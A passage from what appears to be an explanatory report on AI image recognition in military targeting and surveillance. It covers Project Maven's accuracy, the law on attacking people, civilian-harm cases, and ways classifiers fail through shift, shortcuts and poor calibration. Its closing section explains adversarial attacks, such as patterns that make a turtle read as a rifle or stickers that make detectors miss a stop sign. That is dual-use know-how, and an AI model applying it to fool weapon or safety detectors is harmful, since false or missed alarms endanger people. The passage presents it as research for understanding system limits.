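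Putting all this in one program makes it easier to pass on targets, including wrong ones. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if the military began targeting directly from Maven, instead of using it to find targets for people to review.

### The 2024 accuracy figures

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times, citing these figures, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

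These figures are for software that is at least two years old, so they don't show how well the current version works. Air Force Times does not say how many images the test used, which objects they showed, or whether the analysts had a time limit. An accuracy rate for military objects in general would also be weak evidence of how well the software detects rifles, which are much smaller than vehicles. The Pentagon's later announcements about Maven give speeds and numbers of users, but no newer accuracy figure.

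A detector that is worse than people can still find things they miss. If the percentages are shares of real objects found, and people and software miss objects independently, Maven would find 60% of the 16% that people missed, bringing the combined total to about 94%. The real gain is probably smaller, because camouflaged or distant objects are hard for both to detect. The combined results would also include the false alarms from both.

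During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019, most US surveillance was aimed at his compound near Barisha, in Syria. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

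Maven was right that there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was the conclusion about who was inside.

### When the law allows an attack on a person

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977 for wars between states. Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and direct their operations only against military objectives. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules, including this one, as customary law.

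Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or certain similar groups. It does not require civilians to be unarmed. The treaty even lets civilian medical staff carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients without losing protection. Combatants must carry their arms openly in certain situations to keep their legal status, but this does not make everyone who carries a weapon a combatant.

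Civilians lose their protection from attack "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", under Article 51. The treaty doesn't define direct participation, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed three tests in its *Interpretive Guidance* of 2009. An act must meet all of them:

- It must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack.
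- There must be a direct causal link between the act and the harm.
- The act must be designed to support one side in the conflict and to harm the other.

A civilian who fires at an army convoy to help the other side meets all three tests. A bandit who shoots a lorry driver for his cargo fails the third, and a farmer who carries a rifle against wolves fails all of them. Under the guidance, a member of a non-state armed group whose continuing job is to fight can also be attacked between battles. The guidance isn't binding, and the United States has not accepted significant parts of it.

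Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. It gives no percentage for how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the protocol, it stated that the rule applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Since 2023, the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual has required decision-makers to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

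A confidence score of 0.95 for "rifle" does not settle this doubt, because the legal question is about the person. Even if the score were a well-founded probability, it would be the probability that the object is a rifle.

The precautions in Article 57 require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not a civilian or a civilian object, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. They must also not attack a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attack rules of this kind "impose obligations on persons", according to a passage of the US manual quoted in Banner and Backbone's *Geneva's Empty KILLER ROBOT Mandate*. A commander can use a detector to help verify a target but can't transfer the duty to it.

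### A man with a rifle at a checkpoint

Suppose a drone films a man standing beside a road barrier during a war between two states. The detector correctly draws one box around him and another around his rifle.

| Who he may be | Lawful target? | What an image may show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier | Yes, unless he is wounded and out of the fight, captured or surrendering | Uniform or badges, if the picture is sharp enough | Whether the uniform is really his |
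| Policeman | No, unless the police are part of the armed forces or he takes a direct part in hostilities | Uniform or a marked car | The legal status of his force |
| Private guard | Only while taking a direct part, such as defending an ammunition store against enemy troops | The building behind him | Whom his employer told him to keep out |
| Farmer | No, unless he takes a direct part | Work clothes or animals | Why he brought the rifle |
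| Soldier surrendering | No, if he clearly shows his intention and commits no hostile act | Raised hands or a rifle on the ground | What he does after the picture was taken |

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 men who carry rifles at checkpoints in this district are enemy soldiers whom the drone's operators may lawfully attack. With a detector of 95% precision, 95 of every 100 detections would be men with real rifles, and about 28 or 29 of those men would be lawful targets. Perfect precision would raise that number only to 30. The other 70 detections would still count as correct in any test of the detector, but the law would protect those men from attack.

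Longer footage can help show what the man's role is. If he lets farm traffic through and fires on soldiers, he is taking part in the fighting, whatever he is wearing. If he only stops cars and looks in their boots, he could still be a soldier, a policeman or a guard. The operators may need to know which force runs the checkpoint, and they could learn this from intercepted radio messages, a local official or troops close enough to call out to him.

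A detector that labels only "person" and "rifle" may miss a soldier's surrender. If he lifts his rifle above his head in both hands, the labels may stay the same even though his legal position has changed completely. A model that recognises poses might report raised arms, but someone would still have to see that report before the munition landed. A target file that contains only an earlier picture would not show the change.

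If the man aims at someone guarding the checkpoint from the other side, she may have to act in self-defence before she learns who he is. An analyst far from danger who is deciding whether to put him on a target list usually has no such reason to skip verification.

### Speed, coverage and errors

The best-supported argument for systems like Maven is speed. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but before the attack on Iran in February 2026, much of this work took several minutes, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry into a strike on a school. Their account appears in *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

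Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claims a larger gain, with one person doing in four hours what took 50 people two weeks (Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*). Assuming 40-hour weeks, that would cut the human work from 4,000 hours to four. The figure comes from a vendor and doesn't show how many of the eliminated hours had been spent checking for mistakes.

Faster work could make attacks safer. If software prepares a target file in minutes, analysts can use the hours saved to look for signs of civilians, and the law may require them to check more because more checking has become feasible. Software might also apply the same checks every time, whereas tired people forget some. Sankar makes this argument, and a person familiar with Palantir's later additions to Maven told Bloomberg that the additions had already caught some anomalies in target files, but nobody has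 published an error rate to support the argument.

Commanders can also use the time they save to attack more targets, as they did in Iran. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets there in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel and had prepared targets beforehand, so this average isn't the time spent on each target. But the officials said the order for a huge opening attack had left less time to finalise targets.

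One of those targets was an elementary school in Minab, where two missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, on 28 February. The error began with an outdated classification rather than a misread image. The Defense Intelligence Agency had classified the building as a military target when it was part of a naval base, according to Just Security, and later satellite pictures showed a fence, bright paint and playgrounds. One analyst had recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Article 52 of the protocol requires attackers who are unsure whether a school is in military use to presume that it is not.

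Accounts differ on Maven's role in this. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old information, though it was unclear why. Sankar said the reporting was wrong and that human error was probably the cause. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that officers ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

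In all these versions, human review failed. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team examined the site, though it's unclear whether they would have noticed the school. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report and has not released its own inquiry.

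Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises figures for Somalia from Airwars, which records civilian harm. In the two years before Maven arrived, Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the two years after, it counted 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths. The comparison is rough, but at the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly two-thirds of the increase in deaths corresponds to the larger number of strikes.

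Maven may have helped the military find more targets, but President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. The Pentagon classifies which strikes Maven assisted, so outsiders can't compare them with strikes it didn't assist.

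## How image classifiers go wrong without an adversary

An image model learns whatever patterns in its training pictures occur with the correct labels. It goes wrong when a new picture lacks those patterns, or contains them but not the labelled object. Snow, a new camera or a book held at an odd angle can cause these errors without anyone trying to deceive the system.

### New cameras, weather and cities

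Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. A detector trained on sunny streets has learned to recognise cars by their sharp outlines and the dark shadows underneath. At night, a car may appear only as two headlights and some glare, so the patterns the detector relies on are faint or missing.

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime pictures taken from vehicles. They then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness without further training, and reported the loss as a share of the clear-weather score:

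drop = (AP50 in clear weather − AP50 in bad weather) / AP50 in clear weather.

A fall from 60 to 30 counts as a 50% drop. The largest drop was 62.9%, at night. Over all four conditions, the DETR detector kept 69% of its clear-weather score, the lowest share of the five detectors. Scores fell most for buses and least for cars, perhaps because the training pictures contained about 51 cars for every bus. The result for buses is also less certain, since the bad-weather pictures show only 348 of them. The bad-weather pictures came from a separate collection, and the test included no clear-day pictures from it, so different streets and cameras may explain some of the drop.

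A congestion classifier may lose less accuracy in bad weather because a jam fills much of the picture. *Hybrid Congestion Classification Framework Using Flow-Guided Attention and Empirical Mode Decomposition* (2026) reports accuracy of 98.5% on clear days, 96.2% at night and 95.5% in snow. The test had only 200 clips in all, so a few clips could account for the differences. The model had probably also trained on clips from similar conditions, which would make its test easier than the five detectors' test.

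A change in the type of camera can affect accuracy as much as the weather. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) explains that roadside cameras look down from a height, strongly distort distances and cut off vehicles at the edge of the picture, which are all rare in standard training photographs. A standard YOLO detector placed its boxes less accurately on roadside pictures, and further training on real roadside images made the boxes more accurate.

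Road layouts, the mix of vehicles and the light differ from city to city. In a 2026 competition, entrants had to build a traffic detector for a city whose pictures they never saw. *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (Pham, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which scored 47.5 mAP, about twice the 23.2 of the team's starting point. The team first trained the model on 40,000 traffic pictures from other collections, with every label replaced by "object", so that it learned the shapes of vehicles and people before learning to classify them. A variant that turned every picture grey, to stop the model relying on local colours, scored 46.6. The test pictures came from both the training city and the new one, so the gain in the new city alone may be larger or smaller.

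Images from the right place may help a classifier more than a newer model design. In *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios*, Silva (2026) compared four designs on 84,835 vehicle images from seven Brazilian collections, on tasks such as judging whether a vehicle's colour was clear. Changing the source of the images affected the results more than changing the design.

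Weapon detectors have the same problem, as we saw with those that were trained on staged scenes and then did badly on real crimes, so a high score on unseen pictures can mislead a buyer. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* reports a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2% on 2,191 pictures that its weapon detector had not trained on, and treats this as evidence of good generalisation. But those pictures came from the same merged collection as the training data. The test shows that the detector had not merely memorised its training pictures, but not how well it would work on a school's own cameras in January, when people wear gloves and thick coats.

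### Background cues

In the early twentieth century a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), examination showed that he relied on the questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing their faces. Researchers now use his name for models that get the right answer from an unintended cue.

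The best-known example also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, which also supplied the training photographs for the London car detector. The classifier was very accurate on the test pictures, but about a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text in a corner naming the photograph's source, and the classifier relied on this tag. Its score for "horse" fell sharply when the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, and its answer changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari.

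These edits are strong evidence because they changed only the suspected cue. The test score could not have revealed the problem, since the test pictures had the same tags. A deep neural network trained on the same collection did not rely on the tag, but it recognised some aeroplanes partly from the plain blue borders that the software had added to make the pictures square.

A model can also rely too heavily on a cue that is a real part of the object. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues examined a standard image classifier that mislabelled 31% of the purses in its training pictures, and 42% of those without a visible buckle. The researchers did not remove any buckles, so purses without one may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. If a weapon detector depends on the barrel in the same way, it will miss a pistol pointed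 straight at the camera.

Congestion classifiers can use many background cues. The London classifier was trained and tested on the same five locations, so some of its accuracy could have come from recognising a road that was usually full. *Video Contents Understanding using Deep Neural Networks* (2020) used 254 clips from one fixed camera in Seattle. If most jams there occur at rush hour, a model can learn to predict congestion partly from the angle of the light, and it could score well but miss a jam caused by a crash at noon. The staged attack in Seville provides only three backgrounds for weapon detection. A tester could check whether a model relies on such cues by showing it the same corridor with and without a gun, or the same road full and empty.

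### The story of the tank classifier

The most popular example of a classifier relying on a background cue probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it seemed to do so perfectly. Somebody then noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

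The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions of the tank story for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no original report behind any of them. The versions contradict one another on whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and on whether the cue the network learned was the clouds, the shadows, the time of day or how the film was developed.

In 1962 and 1963 Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a simple network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in a 2013 email that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about a tank-detecting network about half a century earlier, and had suggested there that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones.

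Fredkin did not say that anyone had checked his suggestion. Branwen thinks that people retelling it turned it into a finding, and that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the story famous in 1992. Branwen also connects Fredkin's talk with Kanal's project, which is plausible but unproven. If he's right, the network may have been unable to make the mistake, because the group's processing removed overall brightness from its pictures.

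Branwen also thinks such a failure is less likely today, since developers usually standardise the brightness of training pictures or vary it at random. This removes only brightness as a cue, and a classifier can still recognise a source tag or a familiar room in a brighter picture. The horse classifier is therefore a better warning than the tank example.

### Look-alike objects and hidden parts

At a distance, a phone and a pistol may both look like a dark patch a few pixels wide at the end of an arm. Yellapragada and colleagues marked the test pictures in which people held objects that resembled handguns. On 29 such pictures from the Monash set of staged crimes, the best detector for that set scored 73.8, compared with 91.7 on all the Monash test pictures. On 109 such pictures from the Seville set, three of the five detectors did slightly better than on the full set and two did worse. The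 full Seville set was already difficult because its pictures contain many knives and torches.

Pose data increased false detections in the tests described earlier, but it can also prevent them. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) shows an example in which a detector labelled a student's book as a gun, but the error disappeared when the system also used his pose. However, actors' poses may not represent those in real attacks. Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues considered the poses in the staged Seville attack unnatural.

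In traffic images, parked cars look like a queue. Suppose ten cars are parked along a street and two drive past at 2 pixels per frame. The average speed of the twelve cars is 4/12, or 0.33 pixels per frame, so the London speed rule would report congestion on a nearly empty road. An operator can prevent this by marking the parking bays as areas to ignore, which is much easier than listing every object that a person might carry.

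Occlusion, when one thing hides part of another, removes the patterns a detector needs. Yellapragada and colleagues note that in many pictures of real crimes, the hand covers all of the gun except the barrel, which looks like a thin rectangle. On roads, *Evaluating Computer Vision Techniques for Urban Mobility on Large-Scale, Unconstrained Roads* (2021) found that dense traffic made vehicles, other road users, traffic signs and potholes harder to detect. This fits the earlier example in which a detector missed most of the cars in a queue.

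### Things the model never learned

A classifier usually turns its raw outputs into confidence scores that add up to 1. For two labels with raw outputs *a* and *b*, the score of the first is

e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

If *a* is 3 and *b* is 0, the first label gets 0.95. The formula has no output for "neither", so a strange picture can get a high score for one label just because the other fits even less well. London's cameras sometimes show a holding image instead of the road, and a classifier with only the labels "congestion" and "no congestion" must give that image one of them.

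Object detectors can leave part of a picture unlabelled, so they are more likely to overlook an unfamiliar object. A detector trained only on firearms and knives, for example, has no label for an iron rod. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* therefore uses 336 frames of iron, wooden and plastic rods, selected from 15 scenes that the researchers filmed with a phone. These frames give the detector a label for rods, but phone footage shot at eye level is a poor substitute for footage from a ceiling camera.

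Adding labels creates a new problem, because most rods are not weapons. If a builder carried one past a school, the system would correctly detect the rod but raise an unnecessary alert.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Of 100 detections with a score of about 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort detections into bins by score and, for each bin, compare the average score *c* with the share of correct detections *a*. With *n* detections in the bin and *N* altogether,

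ECE = the sum over all bins of (*n* / *N*) × |*a* − *c*|.

Suppose a weapon detector reports 200 possible guns at a threshold of 0.4. The numbers are invented.

| Scores | Detections | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 40 | 0.95 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

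The ECE is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.17, so the scores are off by 17 percentage points on average. The gap is nearly twice as large for the highest scores, which are most likely to lead to a police response. This isn't visible in the average because only 40 detections fall in that bin.

A low ECE doesn't make the scores useful either. In this example, 96 of the 200 detections (48%) are correct. A system that gave every detection a score of 0.48 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help a guard decide which alert to check first. ECE also excludes guns the detector missed, since they have no score.

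A change in the base rate can break calibration even when the new pictures look like the old ones. Suppose half the test pictures contained a gun, and detections with a score of 0.9 were correct nine times out of ten. On a camera where one picture in 10,000 contains a gun, the same detector would produce about 1,111 false detections with that score for each correct one. Such a change could explain the 90% rating that the students' complaint alleges for the Kenwood alert.

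Overconfidence became a major research topic in 2017, when Chuan Guo and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the deep image classifiers of the time tended to be more confident than accurate, whereas a small network from the 1990s was well calibrated. They recommended temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, chosen using labelled pictures that the model did not train on. With a temperature of 2, raw outputs of 3 and 0 become 1.5 and 0, and the confidence score for the first label drops from 0.95 to 0.82. The classifier still picks the same label, so temperature scaling corrects the confidence score without improving accuracy.

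Those classifiers are old, and the size of the problem in current detectors depends on their design. When Mahin and colleagues compared their five detectors across weather conditions, the YOLO models had the lowest ECE. This only ranks the detectors and doesn't establish that the YOLO models' scores are safe to read as probabilities at night. Temperature scaling wouldn't guarantee that either if the developer chose the temperature using daytime pictures.

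### Confidence far from the training data

Calibration is hardest for pictures unlike any in the training data. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures by one measurement *x*, with "armed" above zero and "unarmed" below, and all its training pictures lie between −2 and 2. If its score for "armed" is 1 / (1 + e^(−2*x*)), a picture at 2 gets 0.98, and one at 10 gets more than 0.99999999. The classifier's confidence is highest outside the range of its training data because its formula extends the pattern from the training pictures.

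A Gaussian process is a model that classifies a new input by its similarity to the training examples. It gives a label a high score when the input is close to many examples with that label. If there are two possible labels, both scores move back towards 0.5 as the input gets further from all the training examples.

A deep network and a Gaussian process can therefore be equally accurate on familiar pictures but behave differently on unfamiliar ones. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would miss this difference, but it would matter to an officer using an ally's model in a new country, because the Gaussian process could indicate high uncertainty about pictures unlike those it was trained on.

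One reason Gaussian processes have not replaced deep networks is that, in the basic method, doubling the number of training examples makes the main calculation take about eight times as long. Another is that they need a good measure of similarity. Two pictures of the same corridor may differ in only a few pixels even if one shows a gun, so a Gaussian process that compared raw pixels would treat them as nearly identical.

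### Unequal errors between groups

In April 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, reported a test of Google Vision, a commercial service that labels pictures. The service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" to a similar picture of a light-skinned person. When the testers covered the dark-skinned hand with a lighter colour, the "gun" label disappeared.

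Google apologised and adjusted the confidence scores the service needed to return a gun label. It said the service had mislabelled objects as firearms across a range of skin tones and that it had found no evidence of systematic bias. A few pictures can't settle whether there was systematic bias, because they can't show how often the error occurs in each group. The edited picture is better evidence than the first pair because the hand, the object and the background stayed the same. However, the lighter skin colour also changed the contrast around the thermometer, which may be how skin colour affected the result.

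Other image software has shown such differences in larger tests. Singla and colleagues cite earlier research in which several commercial programs that judged gender made significantly more errors on women with darker skin. They also cite a commercial program for reading emotions that systematically failed on young children.

A model can make unequal errors without receiving a label for race or age. Apart from differences in contrast, the training pictures can cause these errors in two ways. First, training reduces the average error, so if 90% of the pictures show light-skinned people, an improvement of one percentage point on those counts as much as nine points on the rest. Second, if dark-skinned people in the collection hold guns more often than phones, perhaps because many pictures come from crime films, skin colour can become a background cue like the tag on the horse pictures.

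A fair test, with people of different skin tones holding the same objects, would need many pictures. If the true rate of false detections were 1% in one group and 2% in another, a tester would need about 2,300 independent pictures of each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Yellapragada and colleagues labelled their pictures for occlusion, blur and similar objects but not for skin tone, so testers can't use their benchmark to compare false detections by skin tone without more labelling.

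Even equal error rates would not guarantee equal treatment. If one school has twice as many cameras as another, its pupils will face about twice as many false alarms from the same software.

In traffic, unequal errors affect people differently depending on where and how they travel. If a detector misses more buses than cars in bad weather, as in the driving pictures, a controller may give too little green time to a road carrying many bus passengers. This is also unfair, but it is less harmful than a mistaken search at gunpoint, and the city can correct it with passenger counts.

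### Remedies and their limits

Testing on local pictures comes first because it can reveal most of these failures before anyone relies on the system. The test should include pictures taken at night and in winter, pictures of crowds and ordinary objects, and pictures from every camera with an unusual view. Even if a detector finds all 30 weapons that volunteers carry past the cameras, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. Volunteers who know about the test may also hold a gun more visibly than an attacker would. The results become less reliable when someone moves a camera, changes the lighting or updates the software.

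Another option is abstention, in which the system gives no answer in doubtful cases and refers them to a person. With the detector in the calibration table, an operator could refer all detections scoring from 0.4 to 0.8 and send an immediate alert for anything higher. People would then check 160 of the 200 detections, but 14 of the 40 immediate alerts would still be false. Abstention only catches low-scoring errors, so it would miss this detector's worst errors, which have high scores.

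Abstention is also riskier when detecting weapons than when detecting traffic jams, because a possible gun has to be checked sooner. The operator must therefore decide in advance what the system does if nobody reviews an uncertain detection in time. If it calls the police by default, many of the false alarms that abstention was meant to prevent will still reach them.

Out-of-distribution detection separately checks whether a picture resembles the training data. One common method turns each picture into a list of features and measures its distance from the nearest training pictures. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026) tested this kind of distance on the related task of detecting unusual events, such as a cyclist on a footpath. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual frame scores higher than a normal one, and guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was 0.704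 when the training and test frames came from the same collection, but 0.499 when they came from different ones.

The features mostly described the place, so on a new camera even ordinary frames were far from the training frames, and the distance no longer separated a cyclist from an empty path. The model with the best average on familiar scenes had the worst average on new ones. At a threshold that caught 90% of unusual frames, the median false-alarm rate was about 32,000 an hour, out of 36,000 frames. These were simple detectors with no training on weapons or congestion, so the exact figures don't apply to those tasks, but the method could have the same weakness in them. It may correctly flag that a camera is new without showing which detections on that camera are wrong.

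Even a simple check of the conditions can be wrong. *An Optimized YOLOv5 Based Approach For Real-time Vehicle Detection At Road Intersections* (2025) describes a traffic system in which a small network chooses between a daytime and a night-time detector. The network treats a cloudy or rainy day as night, which might be the better choice if the picture is dark enough. A check of this kind would also be unlikely to flag an image of a crisp packet outside a school, because the scene is ordinary.

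Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces the single label with a set of possible labels. It comes with a guarantee that the set will contain the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. The operator needs some labelled pictures that the model did not train on, and the method works as follows:

1. For each of these pictures, compute 1 minus the model's score for the true label. A large value means that the model did badly.
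2. Sort the values from smallest to largest. With 99 pictures and a target of 90%, take the 90th value. Suppose it is 0.65.
3. For a new picture, keep every label with a score of at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.

If the scores for a new picture are 0.55 for "gun", 0.40 for "phone" and 0.05 for "umbrella", the system reports "gun or phone". That gives the guard a better reason to look again than "gun, 55%". In traffic, if the system reported both "congestion" and "no congestion", the controller would know to check the picture herself.

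The 90% is an average over all pictures, which is a serious weakness when weapons are rare. If one picture in 1,000 shows a gun, a system could leave "gun" out of the set every time and still be right on 99.9% of pictures. The operator can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off from pictures of guns. A target of 95% requires at least 19 such pictures. She could also calculate a cut-off for each group of people, but would need more pictures to do so.

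The guarantee also holds only if the new pictures come from the same source and conditions as the labelled ones. A traffic authority can meet this requirement fairly well by labelling a fresh random sample from its cameras every month. A school has no pictures of real attacks on its own premises, so it has to stage them with volunteers, and the guarantee then covers only guns carried the way the volunteers carried them.

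## How image classifiers are deliberately deceived

A model can misclassify a crisp packet as a gun by accident, but people can also design an object or alter a picture to make the model fail. Tests on ordinary pictures don't measure this risk, because an attacker searches for the rare inputs that the model gets wrong.

### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Write a picture as a list *x* of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and let *f*(*x*) be the label that the model gives it. If that label is correct, then *x* + *δ* is an adversarial example when

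*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*), and |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

The bound *ε* keeps the change so small that a person would still give the picture its original label. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label the model should give. Stickers need a different bound, which lets the pixels they cover change by any amount but keeps the rest of the picture the same.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why small changes to an image can matter so much. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a linear classifier looks for congestion in grey versions of London's camera stills, which measure 352 by 288 pixels (101,376 in total), and each weight is either 0.015 or −0.015. A total above zero means "congestion". A picture of an empty road has a total of −3,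 which gives "congestion" a confidence score of 0.05.

An attacker now changes every pixel by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. He brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others. Each pixel adds only 0.00006 to the total, but with an average weight size *m* and *n* pixels, together they add

*ε* × *m* × *n* = 1/255 × 0.015 × 101,376 = 5.96.

The total rises to 2.96 and the confidence score to 0.95, although the road looks as empty as before. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.02, so ordinary camera noise would hardly affect this classifier.

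Goodfellow and his co-authors tested a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which is visible but leaves the digits readable. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because these networks behave almost linearly around any one picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that networks were less linear in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. Linearity therefore explains only part of the weakness of deep networks, though it does explain the weakness of linear models.

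### Where an attacker can interfere

An attacker can alter the images a trained model receives or the data developers train it on. Altering the training data is called poisoning. Either attack can be digital or physical.

| | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on an input | Changing pixels between the camera and the model | Putting a printed pattern in front of the camera |
| Attack on training data | Adding false labels or altered pictures to a data set | Placing misleading objects where an opponent collects pictures |

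An attack on an input lasts only while the altered object is in the picture, whereas poisoning the training data can affect every copy of the model until somebody retrains it.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the model and can calculate which changes to an image will mislead it. In a black-box attack, the attacker designs the changes on a similar model and hopes they also work on the real one.

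### The turtle, the toaster and the stop sign

Small digital changes to an image often stop misleading a classifier once the image is printed, because distance, angle and light alter what the camera records. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore searched for colour patterns that misled a classifier on average over many simulated views. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in two. It recognised the turtle without the pattern every time. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso did so in 59 of 100 photographs.

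The researchers picked "rifle" at random from the available labels, but the result shows that someone could use a harmless object to trigger a false weapon alarm. Anyone who checked the picture would see a turtle, so the attack is most dangerous where a system alerts armed people before anyone has checked.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a bright sticker that works against many backgrounds, without trying to keep the change to the picture small. VGG-16, the classifier that the London traffic team had adapted, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, it output "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker exploits the fact that a classifier must give the whole picture one label. The researchers expected an object detector to label the sticker as a toaster and still find the banana. The sticker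 had some effect on a phone app whose model they had not used, but only when it filled much of the picture.

For *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. Against a second classifier, a similar attack succeeded in 80% of the stationary pictures and 87.5% of the frames. But the researchers had cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the stickers produced the intended label only 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second.

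### Whether the signs also fooled detectors

A car has to detect a sign before it can classify it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues thought the cropping explained the difference. The classifiers had received 32 by 32 pixel pictures with the sign filling the frame. A detector has to place its own box around the sign, usually a little off, and it also uses the surroundings. A pattern must therefore work at many sizes and positions to fool it. The researchers claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

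*ShapeShifter* (2018) describes altered stop signs that fooled the object detector Faster R-CNN, but a person would probably notice such large changes. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) adapted their earlier attack to another detector, YOLO. Outdoors, YOLO missed the stop sign in 72.5% of frames when a poster covered it and in 63.5% when it carried stickers. Faster R-CNN missed the sign with the poster in 40.2% of frames, although the poster was not designed for that detector. The attacks worked at up to 30 feet (about 9 metres).

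### From the laboratory to cars on sale

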